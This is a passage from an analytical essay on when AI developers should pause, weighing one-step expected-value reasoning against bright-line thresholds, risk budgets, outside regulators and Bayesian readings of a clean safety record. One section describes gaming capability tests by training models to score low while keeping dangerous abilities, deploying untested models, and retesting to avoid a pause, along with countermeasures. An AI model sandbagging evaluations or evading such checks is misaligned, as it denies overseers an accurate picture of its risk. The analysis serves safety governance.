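| 8 | 4.0% | 2.00% | 1.72% | 16.7% | 96.6 |

The company with the true figures stops after three steps, with a cumulative risk of about 3% and an expected value of about 102.8, the highest in the table. The company that estimates the hazard at half its true value continues through the seventh step, which narrowly passes (1.750% against 1.754%). Its cumulative risk is then about 13%, and its plan has an expected value of about 98.9, less than the 100 it would have kept by never starting.

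Smaller errors do much less damage. A company that puts the hazard a quarter too low takes one step too many and loses less than 0.2 as a result. The method can therefore work with imperfect estimates, but they must be better than half right, and nobody has measured the hazard of an AI training run with close to that accuracy.

A fixed line anywhere from the first step to the sixth would have served the second company better than its own judgement. But if the company had set a line in advance using the same halved figures, it would have placed it after step seven. A preset threshold protects against underestimation only if people estimate the hazard better beforehand than they do with the finished model in front of them.

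### What else breaks the result

Even perfect estimates don't help if other people bear the losses. Suppose the company keeps every gain but owns only 10 of the 100 at stake. Its limit for the first step is then 2/12, or about 17%, and it continues for eleven steps. The chance of disaster reaches about 29%, and the expected value for everyone together falls to about 87. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, using a model of how an economy adopts a technology such as generative AI. In their model, society does best by adopting the technology gradually and speeding up as people learn about the risks, but firms that don't bear all the damage they cause don't follow that path.

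Present bias has a similar effect inside one organisation. A manager who gives the future half its proper weight, and who will enjoy the gain from the next release immediately, accepts roughly twice the hazard they should. A year earlier, the same manager might have planned to stop after three steps, because the gains and losses were both in the future. When the fourth step arrives, its gain is immediate and the loss is still only a possibility, so the manager goes ahead.

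The theory of stopping also assumes that the company can stop after any step. Suppose the first release brings in customers and lenders who would make it impossible to quit before the seventh. The first step alone passes the test easily, at 0.5% against a limit of 1.96%, but taking it commits the company to seven steps worth 98.9. Keeping 100 is better, so the company should never begin. Anyone who applies the test has to count the later steps that a step makes unavoidable.

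Finally, the test compares going ahead with stopping for good, but not with waiting to learn more. At the third step in the table, the stake is 104 and the hazard is 1.5%. Suppose that hazard is the average of two equally likely cases, a safe model and one with a 3% hazard, and that a month of testing would reveal which one the company has. Going ahead at once is worth about 104.4 and stopping is worth 104, so the step passes the test even though it comes too soon. Testing the model first is worth 105, minus the value lost to a month's delay, because the company would release the model only if it was safe.

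Researchers disagree about whether waiting brings information. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish *learning by waiting*, which happens as time passes, from *learning by doing*, which happens only as people scale a technology up. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, argues that if regulators discover harms only through real use, they should generally want faster adoption, so that the harms appear sooner and someone can react. Gans adds in the working paper that this case is stronger when adoption is reversible. That condition matters a lot here, because nobody learns anything useful from a disaster that ends the sequence of steps. A company can withdraw a chatbot that gives bad advice and learn from the failure, but it can't withdraw a model that has escaped its control.

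A middle course is to learn from small-scale trials. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes that a regulator first decide whether to allow immediate release or require a trial in a sandbox, a restricted setting for experiments, and then use the results to approve or withdraw the system. In the paper's model, this achieves the best outcome for society, but a tax on harm doesn't, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't see what each of them expects. This approach still judges each step on current evidence, but it restores the option to wait and has the regulator, rather than the developer, make the judgement.

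### Whether a cautious plan survives second thoughts

Environmental economists have studied a harder version of the problem, in which nobody knows where the danger begins. In the model in *Precaution, Information and Time-Inconsistency* (Martimort and Guillouet, 2020), a decision-maker uses a risky technology at a level they can adjust at any time. The use adds up, as emissions do in the atmosphere, and once the total passes a hidden tipping point, the chance of catastrophe jumps permanently. Martimort and Guillouet examine whether a decision-maker who chooses the best plan at the start would still want to follow it later.

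The answer depends on whether they notice when they pass the tipping point. If they do, the plan is still the best one at every later date, as long as nothing has happened, and a fixed cap on early use only does harm. If they can pass the tipping point without knowing it, they start out wanting to commit to low use later, but when the time comes they recalculate and choose more. This is time inconsistency in the strict sense, because they haven't learned anything they didn't foresee. A cap that nobody can adjust for a fixed period may then be worth having, even though it ignores whatever people find out while it lasts.

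AI looks more like the second kind. A company might not find out for some time that its model could help someone build a weapon or had learned to deceive its testers.

Later work by the same economists makes the result less discouraging. *Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) shows that the best decision depends on both the total use so far and the chance of having survived this long, which reflects how likely it is that the tipping point has already been passed. Two histories with the same total can therefore call for different decisions. If most of the use came early and nothing has happened since, the tipping point is probably still ahead, but if the total shot up last month, survival so far is only weak evidence of that. A decision-maker who tracks both can recalculate at every date and stay on the best path, while one who tracks only the total has to commit to a rule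 in advance. Losing the history may do little harm, since an earlier version of the paper (Guillouet and Martimort, 2024) concluded that decision-makers who can't observe past actions lose only a little welfare by departing from the best path.

In this model, a sensible decision-maker becomes more careful with each safe year, whereas the one-more-step argument treats a clean record as a reason to continue. If the tipping point has already passed, holding back achieves nothing, because further use no longer changes the danger. Each year without a catastrophe makes it more likely that the tipping point is still ahead and that restraint can still help. In one worked case, the decision-maker is initially 90% sure that the tipping point has passed and acts at a level of 1.85, close to the reckless optimum of 2. As safe years accumulate, the best level falls to about 0.2 just before the last possible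 tipping point. This result depends on the danger rising only once. If the danger keeps rising, restraint still helps after the first tipping point, and a safe record can also support other conclusions.

Organisations also change leaders. In *Institutional Design For Environmental Acts*, Guillouet and Martimort (2026) model a succession of officials who each see the current total but ignore what can be learned from having survived so far. Together they act too aggressively early on. If they are also too pessimistic, meaning too ready to believe that they have already passed the tipping point, a temporary cap on early actions helps, at least when the tipping point's farthest possible location is either very near or very distant. Pessimism leads to recklessness here for the same reason that "it's happening anyway" does in AI. If the officials are too optimistic, they may need a minimum level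 of activity instead of a cap. The paper suggests that institutions that retain what they have learned need blunt caps less, which supports keeping good records and experienced staff as well as drawing lines.

Koh and Sanguanmoo offer the most direct support for letting limits move. In their model, a regulator faces a firm that knows at least as much about the technology as the regulator does and has more to gain, or less to lose, than society. The technology is either good or bad, and nobody can scale it back down. The best guarantee against the worst case is an *adaptive speed limit*, a hard cap on how far the firm may scale up in each period, which the regulator resets as evidence comes in. It is the only policy with this guarantee that is also time-consistent, meaning that the regulator will still want to apply it at every later date and so needs no precommitment.

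This supports revising thresholds when the regulator's information changes, but not when the firm merely grows more confident. Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) explains why the difference matters. Where harms are rare and extreme, a firm grows steadily more optimistic as long as no disaster occurs, and the worst case for the regulator is a firm just optimistic enough to continue. A hard quota guards against this case. A company that judges its own steps has no separate regulator to hold it to a quota, and both papers leave open who should set the limits for AI and how anyone would enforce them.

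### Old thresholds can be in the wrong place

People know less when they set a threshold than when they reach it. Koh and Sanguanmoo, for example, think in hindsight that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on "giant AI experiments" was premature, because more powerful systems have done no significant harm since and scaling them up has taught people a great deal. Karnofsky's defence of Anthropic's revised pause commitment relies partly on a similar argument, that people have learned since they wrote the first version. In the worked example, the loss is about 1.4 if the line is drawn two steps too early and about 0.9 if it is drawn two steps too late, so calling a badly placed line cautious is not enough to defend it.

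But ignorance should produce errors in both directions. If early thresholds were honest guesses, some were too strict and others too lax, and learning should tighten many of them. Yet three quarters of the changes that Zhu counted weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. The first drafts may nearly all have been too strict, but a company that says so should be able to show what it learned in each case. The hindsight about the 2023 letter also relies partly on the absence of a disaster since then, which is weaker evidence than it seems when disasters are rare. These points justify asking for the new evidence before a company moves a line, and consulting someone who isn't waiting to launch, but they don't justify keeping a line that is known to be wrong.

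### Safety research needs current models

To make powerful AI safe, researchers need powerful AI to study, and they increasingly use it to do the research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reports an argument by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that safety researchers achieve much more with current models than they could with earlier ones. A company that had paused at the level of 2023 models would have missed that improvement.

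But existing models remain available during a pause. Gan reports that Amodei himself argues for slowing down, because an extra year or two would now improve safety more than it would have before. The next model will always be a better research assistant than the current one, so if that were reason enough to build it, it would also be reason enough to build every model after it.

How much a pause achieves depends on how the laboratory uses its computing power during it. Gan models a laboratory that normally spends 5% of its computing power on safety research and half on making models more capable. If it pauses and gives all of its computing power to customers, it learns about safety at half the usual rate. If it moves the capability half into safety research, it learns roughly 2.2 times as fast as usual. Putting everything into safety raises that only to roughly 2.7 times, because of diminishing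 returns. The scenario takes its main figures from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, eighteen months of full-speed development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. If the laboratory spends a year on safety before following the same path, and puts all its spare computing power into safety, the chance is about 8%, but its customers get nothing for two and a half years.

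These figures depend on untested assumptions, and Gan's main point is that the most important one, how much protection a month of safety research provides, is unknown. If research is less than about 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can keep the monthly risk under the chosen ceiling and also finish within a year of the full-speed date. The scenario is more instructive about when to pause. Models already in use still pose a risk during a pause, but they are weak at the start of the scenario, so a year of waiting then adds less than two percentage points of risk. A laboratory that waits for one more useful model, and then another, may delay its pause until the monthly risk is rising fastest.

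### Pausing alone can hand over the lead

If a careful company stops and a careless one doesn't, the world may end up with the careless company's model and no others. This is the reason developers give most readily for not pausing alone, and the one-step test shows when it is a good one. Let *r* be the chance that a rival causes the disaster. If *r* is the same whatever the company does, the test becomes

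(1 − *r*)(1 − *h*)(*V* + *b*) > (1 − *r*)*V*

and the factor (1 − *r*) cancels. A reckless rival doesn't by itself make the company's next step any more acceptable. What matters is whether taking the step changes the rival's risk. Suppose *r* is 5% if the company pauses, and *V* and *b* are 100 and 2 as before. If going ahead would cut *r* to 3%, perhaps by keeping customers and talent away from the rival, the highest hazard worth accepting rises from 1.96% to about 4%. If going ahead would instead hurry the rival along and raise *r* to 6%, it falls to about 0.9%. A company that defends a step by pointing to its rivals therefore owes an estimate of which way its own step pushes them.

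A company that is ahead can also give up some of its lead to pause. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project estimates the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and thinks the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader's progress halted. On those figures, the fear of losing the lead is a reason to keep a pause under a year, but not to refuse a three-month pause.

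Even a pause of that length may not use up three months of lead. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple pictures of what happens when a laboratory starts again. In one, progress resumes at the old rate and the laboratory loses the time it spent paused. In the other, it quickly catches up to where it would have been, because chips and methods kept improving during the pause. That would preserve its lead but also produce a sudden jump in capability, just when people most need time to examine each model carefully. AI Impacts thinks the real outcome is somewhere between the two and doesn't claim to know where. A laboratory also learns from each training run how to do the next, larger one, which makes a full catch-up less likely. To avoid a jump when a fixed ceiling on training suddenly ends, AI Impacts prefers safety audits of each large training run, or perhaps a ceiling that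 rises gradually.

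## The case for bright lines and the objections to them

A fixed line can protect a company that underestimates the hazard, but only if the company keeps to it. Defenders of bright lines therefore have to explain why a company would stop when a model reaches the line. One reason is that everyone knows to expect a stop at a conspicuous limit. The other is that crossing once makes later crossings more likely, a downside missing from the one-more-step argument.

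### Why conspicuous limits hold

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) described a negotiator who has been demanding 60% and retreats to 50%, where he can hold firm. If he retreats to 49%, the other side will expect him to keep retreating. The extra percentage point is worth little, but by conceding it he gives up the one obvious place to stop. Similarly, troops who fall back to a river can expect to hold it, because both armies see it as the natural line. Nobody would expect them to make a stand two miles further back. The case for stopping at such a place may be no stronger than "If not here, where?" Schelling called these places *focal points*, outcomes that people settle on because each expects the others to notice them too.

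Schelling concluded that a durable limit has to differ from its alternatives in kind, not degree. His example is poison gas in the Second World War. "No gas" was simple enough for enemies to settle on with hardly any negotiation, whereas "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom.

He also proposed a test in which several people separately write down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons and win a prize if they all write the same one. He predicted that only simple, all-or-nothing limits would match. If managers at five rival AI companies each wrote down where to pause, a few might choose "no training run larger than the largest so far". It is hard to imagine two of them independently choosing the same score on the same test of biological knowledge.

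The best evidence that such a line can last is that nobody has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. Schelling (2005), in *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, recalled that in 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow called nuclear war within a decade a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically disarmed. They didn't disarm, and no such war came. By then engineers could make nuclear weapons smaller than the largest conventional bombs, and some planners thought these should count as ordinary artillery. That was a one-more-step argument, and it was correct about the size of the explosion. But "size was no excuse from the curse," Schelling said in a passage reproduced in *Thomas Schelling's Nobel Prize speech*. He had argued decades earlier that the limit rested on a shared expectation that nobody would use these weapons, and that a single use would largely destroy that expectation for later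 wars.

Schelling allowed that the sixty years without nuclear weapons being used in war might have been luck. The nuclear powers could also punish each other for crossing the line, but a company that crosses its own published threshold faces no similar retaliation. A conspicuous line helps restrain a company only if staff, customers, rivals or officials will act when they see it crossed.

### What a single lapse costs

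People also keep rules that nobody else enforces. The psychiatrist George Ainslie argued that they do so by treating each choice as a precedent. A dieter refuses a single harmless dessert because eating it would make the next refusal less likely. Bénabou and Tirole turned this idea into a mathematical model in *Willpower and Personal Rules* (2004). In the model, people can't reliably remember how strong a past temptation felt, so they judge their own willpower by what they did. Someone who remembers giving in expects to give in again, and so may not try to resist.

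Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment by Kirby and Guastello (2001) that supports part of this. The subjects preferred a smaller sum immediately to a larger one in six days, but preferred the larger sum when both were delayed by another ten days. When they learned that they would face the immediate choice five times, and could choose differently each time, 33% switched to waiting. When the experimenters also suggested that the present choice was the best indication of how they would choose later, 46% switched, although the sample was too small to show that the suggestion made a difference. The sums in the first choice were the same as before, but people now saw it as part of a series.

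In simplified notation, a person in the model who is tempted to give in will hold out if

*c*/β − *F* ≤ δλ(*K* − *L*)

| Term | For a dieter | For a company at its threshold |
|---|---|---|
| *c* | The discomfort of refusing this dessert | The gain the company gives up by not taking this step |
| β | A number up to 1, which is lower the more the present moment dominates | The same, for its managers |
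| *F* | The later benefit of having refused this once | The expected loss the company avoids by not taking this step |
| δ | The weight given to later occasions | The weight given to later models |
| λ | The chance of remembering the lapse | The chance that people notice the crossing and treat it as a precedent |
| *K* | The value of the future if the diet survives | The value of the future if the threshold still restrains the company |
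| *L* | The value of the future if it doesn't | The value of the future if it no longer does |

The left side is the net sacrifice of keeping the rule once, and the right side is the credibility at stake. The one-more-step argument includes only the left side.

In the third step of the earlier worked example, the stake is 104, the gain is 2 and the hazard is 1.5%, so the expected loss *F* is 1.5% of 106, or 1.59. With patient managers (β = 1), the left side is 2 − 1.59 = 0.41, so the step is worth taking on its own. Suppose the company drew its line just before this step, and crossing it may set off a slide through the seventh step. Taking the third step and stopping is worth about 104.4, while sliding through the seventh is worth about 100.4, so *K* − *L* is about 4. If later steps get full weight (δ = 1), the company should not cross if the chance of a slide is above about 10%. But managers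 who give the future half its proper weight value the gain at 4 instead of 2, and will cross unless they put that chance above about 60%.

A company has only so much credibility to lose, so if a launch is worth more to it than all of that credibility, no rule of this kind will stop the launch. A company that has already weakened several commitments has less credibility left, so its next threshold will be easier to cross. Bénabou and Tirole find the same pattern in people, who resist temptation less often the less they trust their own willpower.

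Keeping records helps because it raises λ. Ainslie noted that patients who write down their lapses have fewer of them. A company could publish a dated account of every decision it makes at a threshold, including how close the model came to it. Without such a record, a developer loses little credibility when it makes a change like Google DeepMind's removal of a number from its threshold, because few people compare the versions.

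The analogy between a person and a company is loose, because a company has no single memory or will. But outsiders and new employees can't see what past managers were thinking, so they too have to judge the company by what it did.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

AI developers may agree that there is danger ahead without knowing where it starts, unlike armies that can both see a river. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how well groups avoid a shared loss in that situation. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into forty groups of ten. Each student had €11 to buy poker chips on the group's behalf, ten at 10 cents and ten more at €1, and kept the rest. Each chip earned every member of the group 5 cents. But if the group bought fewer chips than a critical number, every member lost €15 in half the groups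 and an uncertain amount between €10 and €20 in the other half. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged a number of chips, knowing that neither was binding.

In twenty groups, everyone knew that the critical number was 150. Eighteen of those groups avoided the loss, and the other two failed because one member bought far fewer chips than pledged. In the remaining twenty groups, a spinning wheel set the critical number between 100 and 200 after everyone had bought their chips. None of these groups avoided the loss. They bought about 80 chips on average, roughly half as many as the groups that knew the critical number, although they had proposed higher targets and pledged slightly more. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference.

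The collapse follows from each student's incentives. If the critical number is 150 and the others buy 15 chips each, a student who buys 14 saves €1 but loses €15 because the group falls short. If the critical number could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip improves the group's chance by only one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to each member. The chip also pays each member 5 cents, so it is worth 20 cents to the buyer, who spends €1 on it, and €2 to the group of ten. The group would do best to buy 200 chips, but each member does better by leaving the expensive ones to the others.

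The same sums predict how much uncertainty a group can stand. If the range of possible critical numbers is *w* chips wide, an expensive chip is worth buying when

15/*w* ≥ 1 − 0.05, or *w* ≤ 15.8

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction with five ranges and had ten groups of ten students play each one.

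| Critical number | Width of range | Groups that avoided the loss for certain | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 range each had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss, so cooperation largely survived in that range. Cooperation collapsed in the 140–160 range, as the formula predicts. The results for the narrowest and widest ranges match those in the 2012 paper, so they probably come from the same groups and are not a second confirmation.

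The lesson for AI is that a sharp line is not enough. About a third of the students who faced the 100–200 range proposed a target of exactly 200, which would have made their group completely safe. The target was clear, but students had little reason to meet it exactly, because falling one chip short added only one percentage point to the risk. When the real danger point is known, the danger itself deters people. Barrett, in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, wrote that in such cases "nature herself enforces an agreement". When it isn't known, people have to create a penalty themselves. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, which restricts trade with countries that stay out. AI companies that merely announce the same threshold would face no such penalty.

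The figure of 15.8 doesn't apply to AI companies, because it depends on the €15 loss. With a loss of €150, groups should be able to cooperate over a range about 158 chips wide, which would include the 100–200 case. Companies that believed their own survival was at stake might therefore cooperate despite great uncertainty about where the danger begins. But every student knew the loss was real and knew the range, while AI developers disagree about whether a catastrophic danger point exists at all. The students also acted only once, all at the same time, whereas companies can watch each other and respond, which may help them keep a bargain or give them more chances to break it.

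Even a vague warning may help. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, people in such experiments cooperate more when the danger point is uncertain than when there is none.

### Objections to bright lines

The most common complaint is that any exact line is arbitrary. If a model just below the threshold may run, it seems absurd to forbid one just above it. But an arbitrary line can still be useful. On Tenenbaum and Raffman's account, people may stop at any of several points. Agreeing on a line makes one of those points required, so they don't have to argue again at every step. This reply works only for lines in a sensible region. If a line is conspicuous but badly placed, its defenders need a better reason for it than its visibility.

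It is also doubtful whether capability tests can produce a sharp line, because a model near the threshold can score on either side of it by chance. Suppose a company must pause if its model completes at least ten of twenty hacking tasks. A model that succeeds 60% of the time in the long run will still score below ten in about 13% of tests, and a model that succeeds 40% of the time will score ten or more in about 24% of them. If the company can run the test three times and report the lowest score, it will avoid a pause with the more capable model about a third of the time.

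People who write thresholds often have to choose between a line that is easy to check and one that closely tracks danger. If a company fixes the tasks, the number of attempts and the score in advance, everyone can see whether a model has crossed the threshold, but the score is an imperfect guide to danger. A limit on the computing power used in training is even easier to check, but models trained with the same computing power become more capable as methods improve.

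Developers can also tailor their models to the test. Stopping just below the line is not cheating, since the line exists to make them stop, but it leaves little room for error. Training a model to score low while keeping the dangerous ability is much worse. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) suggests keeping test questions secret, withholding some details of the method and using long tests in which people respond to what the model does. It also warns that a company may deploy a different model from the one tested, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4, and suggests comparing digital fingerprints of the two. These measures make evasion harder, but secrecy also makes the test harder for outsiders to check and its result less conspicuous.

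The last objection is that a strict rule will eventually forbid something plainly harmless, and people will then drop the rule altogether. Bénabou and Tirole's model includes rigid rules that people keep even when doing so harms them greatly, just to avoid looking weak to themselves. They also cite psychologists who found that a small breach of a zero-tolerance rule can lead people to abandon it entirely. If an AI company paused for six months over what turned out to be a faulty test, its managers would find it easier to ignore the next alarm.

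The natural remedy is to write exceptions into the rule. In the model, a flexible rule does better than a rigid one as long as people can later tell a genuine excuse from an invented one. When they can't, the flexible rule stops working, and what replaces it is too lax, too rigid or both. So an AI company can safely include an exception for a faulty test if independent testers can confirm the fault. But if the rule also made an exception for cases where "the overall balance of risks has changed", the company could claim it at every threshold, because no outsider could show that the claim was false.

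### Designs that try to meet the objections

Several designs keep a firm limit but change what it measures or who applies it. They block different ones of the three ways a threshold can be lost.

| Design | Comparing each step only with the last | Treating survival as proof of safety | Reinterpreting or rewriting the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety margin | Blocked if people measure the margin from the danger point | Not blocked | Not blocked |
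| Fixed budget of cumulative risk | Blocked | Blocked if safe steps earn no refund | Not blocked |
| Limit on the rate of increase | Partly blocked | Partly blocked | Not blocked |
| Burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed | Blocked if the required level of safety is absolute | Blocked if a clean record is not enough | Partly blocked |
| Outside body that decides | Not blocked | Not blocked | Blocked if the body is independent |

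#### Safety margins and breakout time

A *safety margin* puts the line well below the point where people expect serious danger, to allow for noisy tests and further progress. Its width can be based on *breakout time*, the time a capable team would need to get from what the rules allow to something dangerous. Negotiators used this idea in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb so that inspectors would have time to discover a violation and governments would have time to react.

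A proposal to define AI thresholds this way aims to set the limit two to three years short of a dangerous model, so that about a year would remain even if the estimate were badly wrong. The margin has to be wide because AI helps to build better AI, which speeds up progress. Suppose building a dangerous model takes ten equal steps, the first lasts twelve months, and each later step takes 20% less time than the last. A team that starts 80% of the way along needs less than four months to finish, and one that starts at 60% needs about nine. To guarantee a year, the limit would have to be at about the halfway mark. If someone discovered a faster training method, officials would have to lower the limit or restrict access to chips, and might even have to order companies to delete existing models.

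Using breakout time makes people estimate how far a model is from danger, rather than only compare it with its predecessor. But a company under pressure can find a more reassuring estimate. A margin also strengthens the one-more-step argument, because everyone knows the line is well short of the danger and can agree that crossing it by one step is probably safe. A margin therefore depends more than other designs on the credibility inequality holding.

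#### A fixed budget of cumulative risk

Under a *risk budget*, each step uses up part of a fixed allowance, based on the risk people estimated beforehand. Safe outcomes don't restore any of the allowance, so a lucky run doesn't make room for more risk. In the earlier table, a company that knew the true hazards and had a budget of 5% would stop after four steps, with a cumulative risk of 4.9%. The company that put every hazard at half its true value would stop after five, believing it had used 3.7% when it had really used 7.3%. That is a serious overrun, but the same company took seven steps and reached a 13% risk when it judged one step at a time.

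The limit still needs a defence when the budget runs out, because the argument for one more step applies just as much to the next step. Developers would also have to share one budget, since with separate budgets the total would grow with the number of developers. If they could draw on the shared budget in any order, each would have a reason to use it up before the others did.

#### A limit on the rate of increase

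A rate limit allows further steps but controls how fast they come. *Rolling thresholds for AGI scaling regulation* proposes a single schedule on which all leading companies train, test and seek approval for their models, with market access for those that comply. A shared schedule would stop companies from leapfrogging each other and raising the baseline every few weeks, and would give harms from one model time to appear before the next arrives. But a rate limit sets no final stopping point. If capability could rise by 10% a quarter, it would still double in less than two years. This design therefore suits people who think the main problem is a lack of time to learn, but not those who think some models should never exist.

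#### A burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed

Most thresholds require a pause once somebody shows that a model is dangerous. The alternative is to require a *rule-out*, a finding that the model has not reached the threshold. In the example with twenty hacking tasks, suppose the company must show with 95% confidence that its model would succeed less than half the time. To pass, the model could succeed on at most five tasks, not nine. A model with a true success rate of 60% would almost never pass, but a model safely below the threshold, at 40%, would still fail about 87% of the time. The company could reduce these false alarms by running many more tasks.

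If companies must stop in doubtful cases, they have a reason to pay for better tests, and they benefit much less from vague wording. The design fails if the judge accepts weak proof. A company could offer its clean record, or argue that its model is no worse than the last one, unless the rule excludes both in advance as insufficient.

#### An outside body that decides

None of these designs prevents a company from rewriting its own rule, which is the main reason to give the decision to someone else, as medical trials do with independent boards. Alaga and Schuett proposed a way to do this across the industry. Testers examine the leading models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models, and tells the other developers, who pause their own similar models. The developer then investigates and adds safeguards, and work resumes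 only when the model meets a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

The proposal comes in four versions. Companies could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract with each other, hire the same auditor, or obey a law. The versions differ mainly in who decides when work may resume. Each developer decides for itself under voluntary pausing, the developers decide together under the contract, the auditor decides under the shared-auditor version, and a regulator decides under the law. Alaga and Schuett considered the shared auditor a good balance between what would help and what companies might accept, and they wanted legal requirements eventually.

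Alaga and Schuett cite a survey in which 93% of 51 experts said that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but developers' incentives make a coordinated pause difficult. A contract to pause may break competition law, and a company that breaks the contract may pay the penalty and carry on. A developer that has fallen behind could welcome a pause as a chance to catch up, and the leader could trigger one to hold back its rivals. *Response to "Coordinated pausing"* adds that companies afraid of losing ground will want clearer evidence of the benefits before they join. The shared limits that OpenAI's leaders proposed in November 2026 would also raise the question of who decides.

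A coordinated pause has a large advantage over a company's private threshold because rivals stop too, so they can't release models that raise the baseline while the careful company waits. But an outside body's standards can also drift. Its officials may compare each model with the last, grow confident after years without a disaster, or come to depend on the companies they oversee. The body therefore needs its own limit, which one of the other designs could supply.

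Companies may also rely too much on the outside body. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, people learn nothing about their own willpower while someone else restrains them, and some who would have learned to restrain themselves don't try once the control ends. Likewise, a company that has paused only on a regulator's orders has given nobody, including its own staff, a reason to expect that it would pause without such orders.

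## What the absence of disaster shows about the next step

A regulator who won't accept a clean record as proof of safety is rejecting reasoning that people use every day, such as when drivers trust an old bridge largely because it hasn't fallen down. Those who want to judge each step of AI development on current evidence have to decide how much weight to give the earlier steps, and those who want fixed lines expect developers to give them too much. Twenty safe steps can make the twenty-first look much safer, slightly more dangerous or exactly as dangerous as before, depending on where one thinks the danger comes from.

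*Bayes' rule*, the standard account of learning from evidence, compares how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis. The ratio of these probabilities is the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose someone thinks the hazard rate is equally likely to be 1% or 10% at every step. The probability of twenty safe steps is about 82% at the lower rate (0.99²⁰) and 12% at the higher one (0.9²⁰). The ratio is nearly 7 to 1, so this person should now be about 87% sure of the lower rate. If the choice were instead between 1% and 0.1%, the same record would be likely under both rates (82% and 98%), and someone who began undecided would end up only about 55% sure of the lower one. A short clean record can therefore be strong evidence against large risks, but it is weak evidence against small risks that add up over many steps.

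### The same unknown risk at every step

In the eighteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident anyone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has always risen so far. His method also works for a series of steps that all carry the same unknown hazard *h*. He assumed that, before any evidence came in, every value of *h* from 0 to 1 was equally likely. The chance of *n* safe steps is then the average of (1 − *h*)ⁿ over all those values:

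∫₀¹ (1 − *h*)ⁿ d*h* = 1/(*n* + 1)

The chance of *n* + 1 safe steps is likewise 1/(*n* + 2). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next step is safe after *n* safe ones, (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which leaves a hazard of

1/(*n* + 2)

After twenty safe steps, the estimated chance of disaster at the next step is 1/22, or about 4.5%, down from 50% before the first step. The estimate then falls more slowly, taking 48 safe steps in total to reach 2% and 98 to reach 1%.

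Doctors have a related rule for complications that haven't happened yet. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set it out in 1983, in a paper that asked whether everything is all right if nothing goes wrong. They looked for the largest hazard that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean record:

(1 − *h*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small hazards, the solution is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This approximation is called the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero. If none of 167 patients has had a complication, the true rate could still be as high as 1.8%. The rule is meant for more than thirty cases. For twenty steps it gives 15%, while the exact figure is 13.9%.

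The 13.9% figure is an upper limit on the hazard, not an estimate of it. If the hazard were that high, the chance of at least one disaster in the next twenty steps would be 95%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that people who use such limits to be conservative can make worse decisions. For instance, a company that assumed, out of caution, that its rival's hazard was 14% per step would have a strong reason to race.

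They also point out that different ways of representing ignorance give different answers. Laplace treated every possible value of the hazard as equally likely, which gives a hazard of 4.5% after twenty safe steps. Another standard formula, which puts more weight on values near 0 and 1, gives 2.4%. They advise using whatever one already knows, since "it is better to be candid than conservative". Few people would start from a 50% chance that the first small AI model destroys the world. Someone who starts at 1%, with as much confidence as if they had already watched a hundred steps, should lower the estimate only to 1/120, or 0.83%, after twenty safe ones. The record changes this person's estimate very little, so the estimate still depends mostly on their reasons for starting at 1%.

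### Steps that are not alike

The rule of three applies to independent trials with a constant probability, according to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook. AI development fits that description badly. A company might have released fifteen chatbots that only answered questions, then five that could also act on their own, by sending emails and running programs. Only the last five of those twenty steps are relevant to the next model that can act on its own. With five steps, Laplace's rule gives a hazard of 1/7, or about 14%, and the exact 95% limit is about 45%. The company would have no relevant steps for the first model that runs a laboratory without supervision.

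People can disagree in good faith about which past steps are evidence about the next one. Each model closely resembles the one before it, so all twenty look relevant in the one-more-step argument, but small differences add up, and the twenty-first model may have little in common with the first. The steps may also have been safe for a shared reason. If all twenty models came from the same base model and went to the same kind of customer, they amount to fewer than twenty separate trials.

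A rising hazard is especially hard to detect from a run of safe steps. In an earlier example, the hazard started at 0.1% and rose by 0.05 percentage points with each step. The chance of getting through 20 steps safely is about 89% on that path, compared with 98% if the hazard stays at 0.1%. Someone who initially thought the two paths equally likely would still, after 20 safe steps, give the rising path a probability of about 48%. On that path, step 21 is eleven times as dangerous as step 1.

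### A hidden danger point

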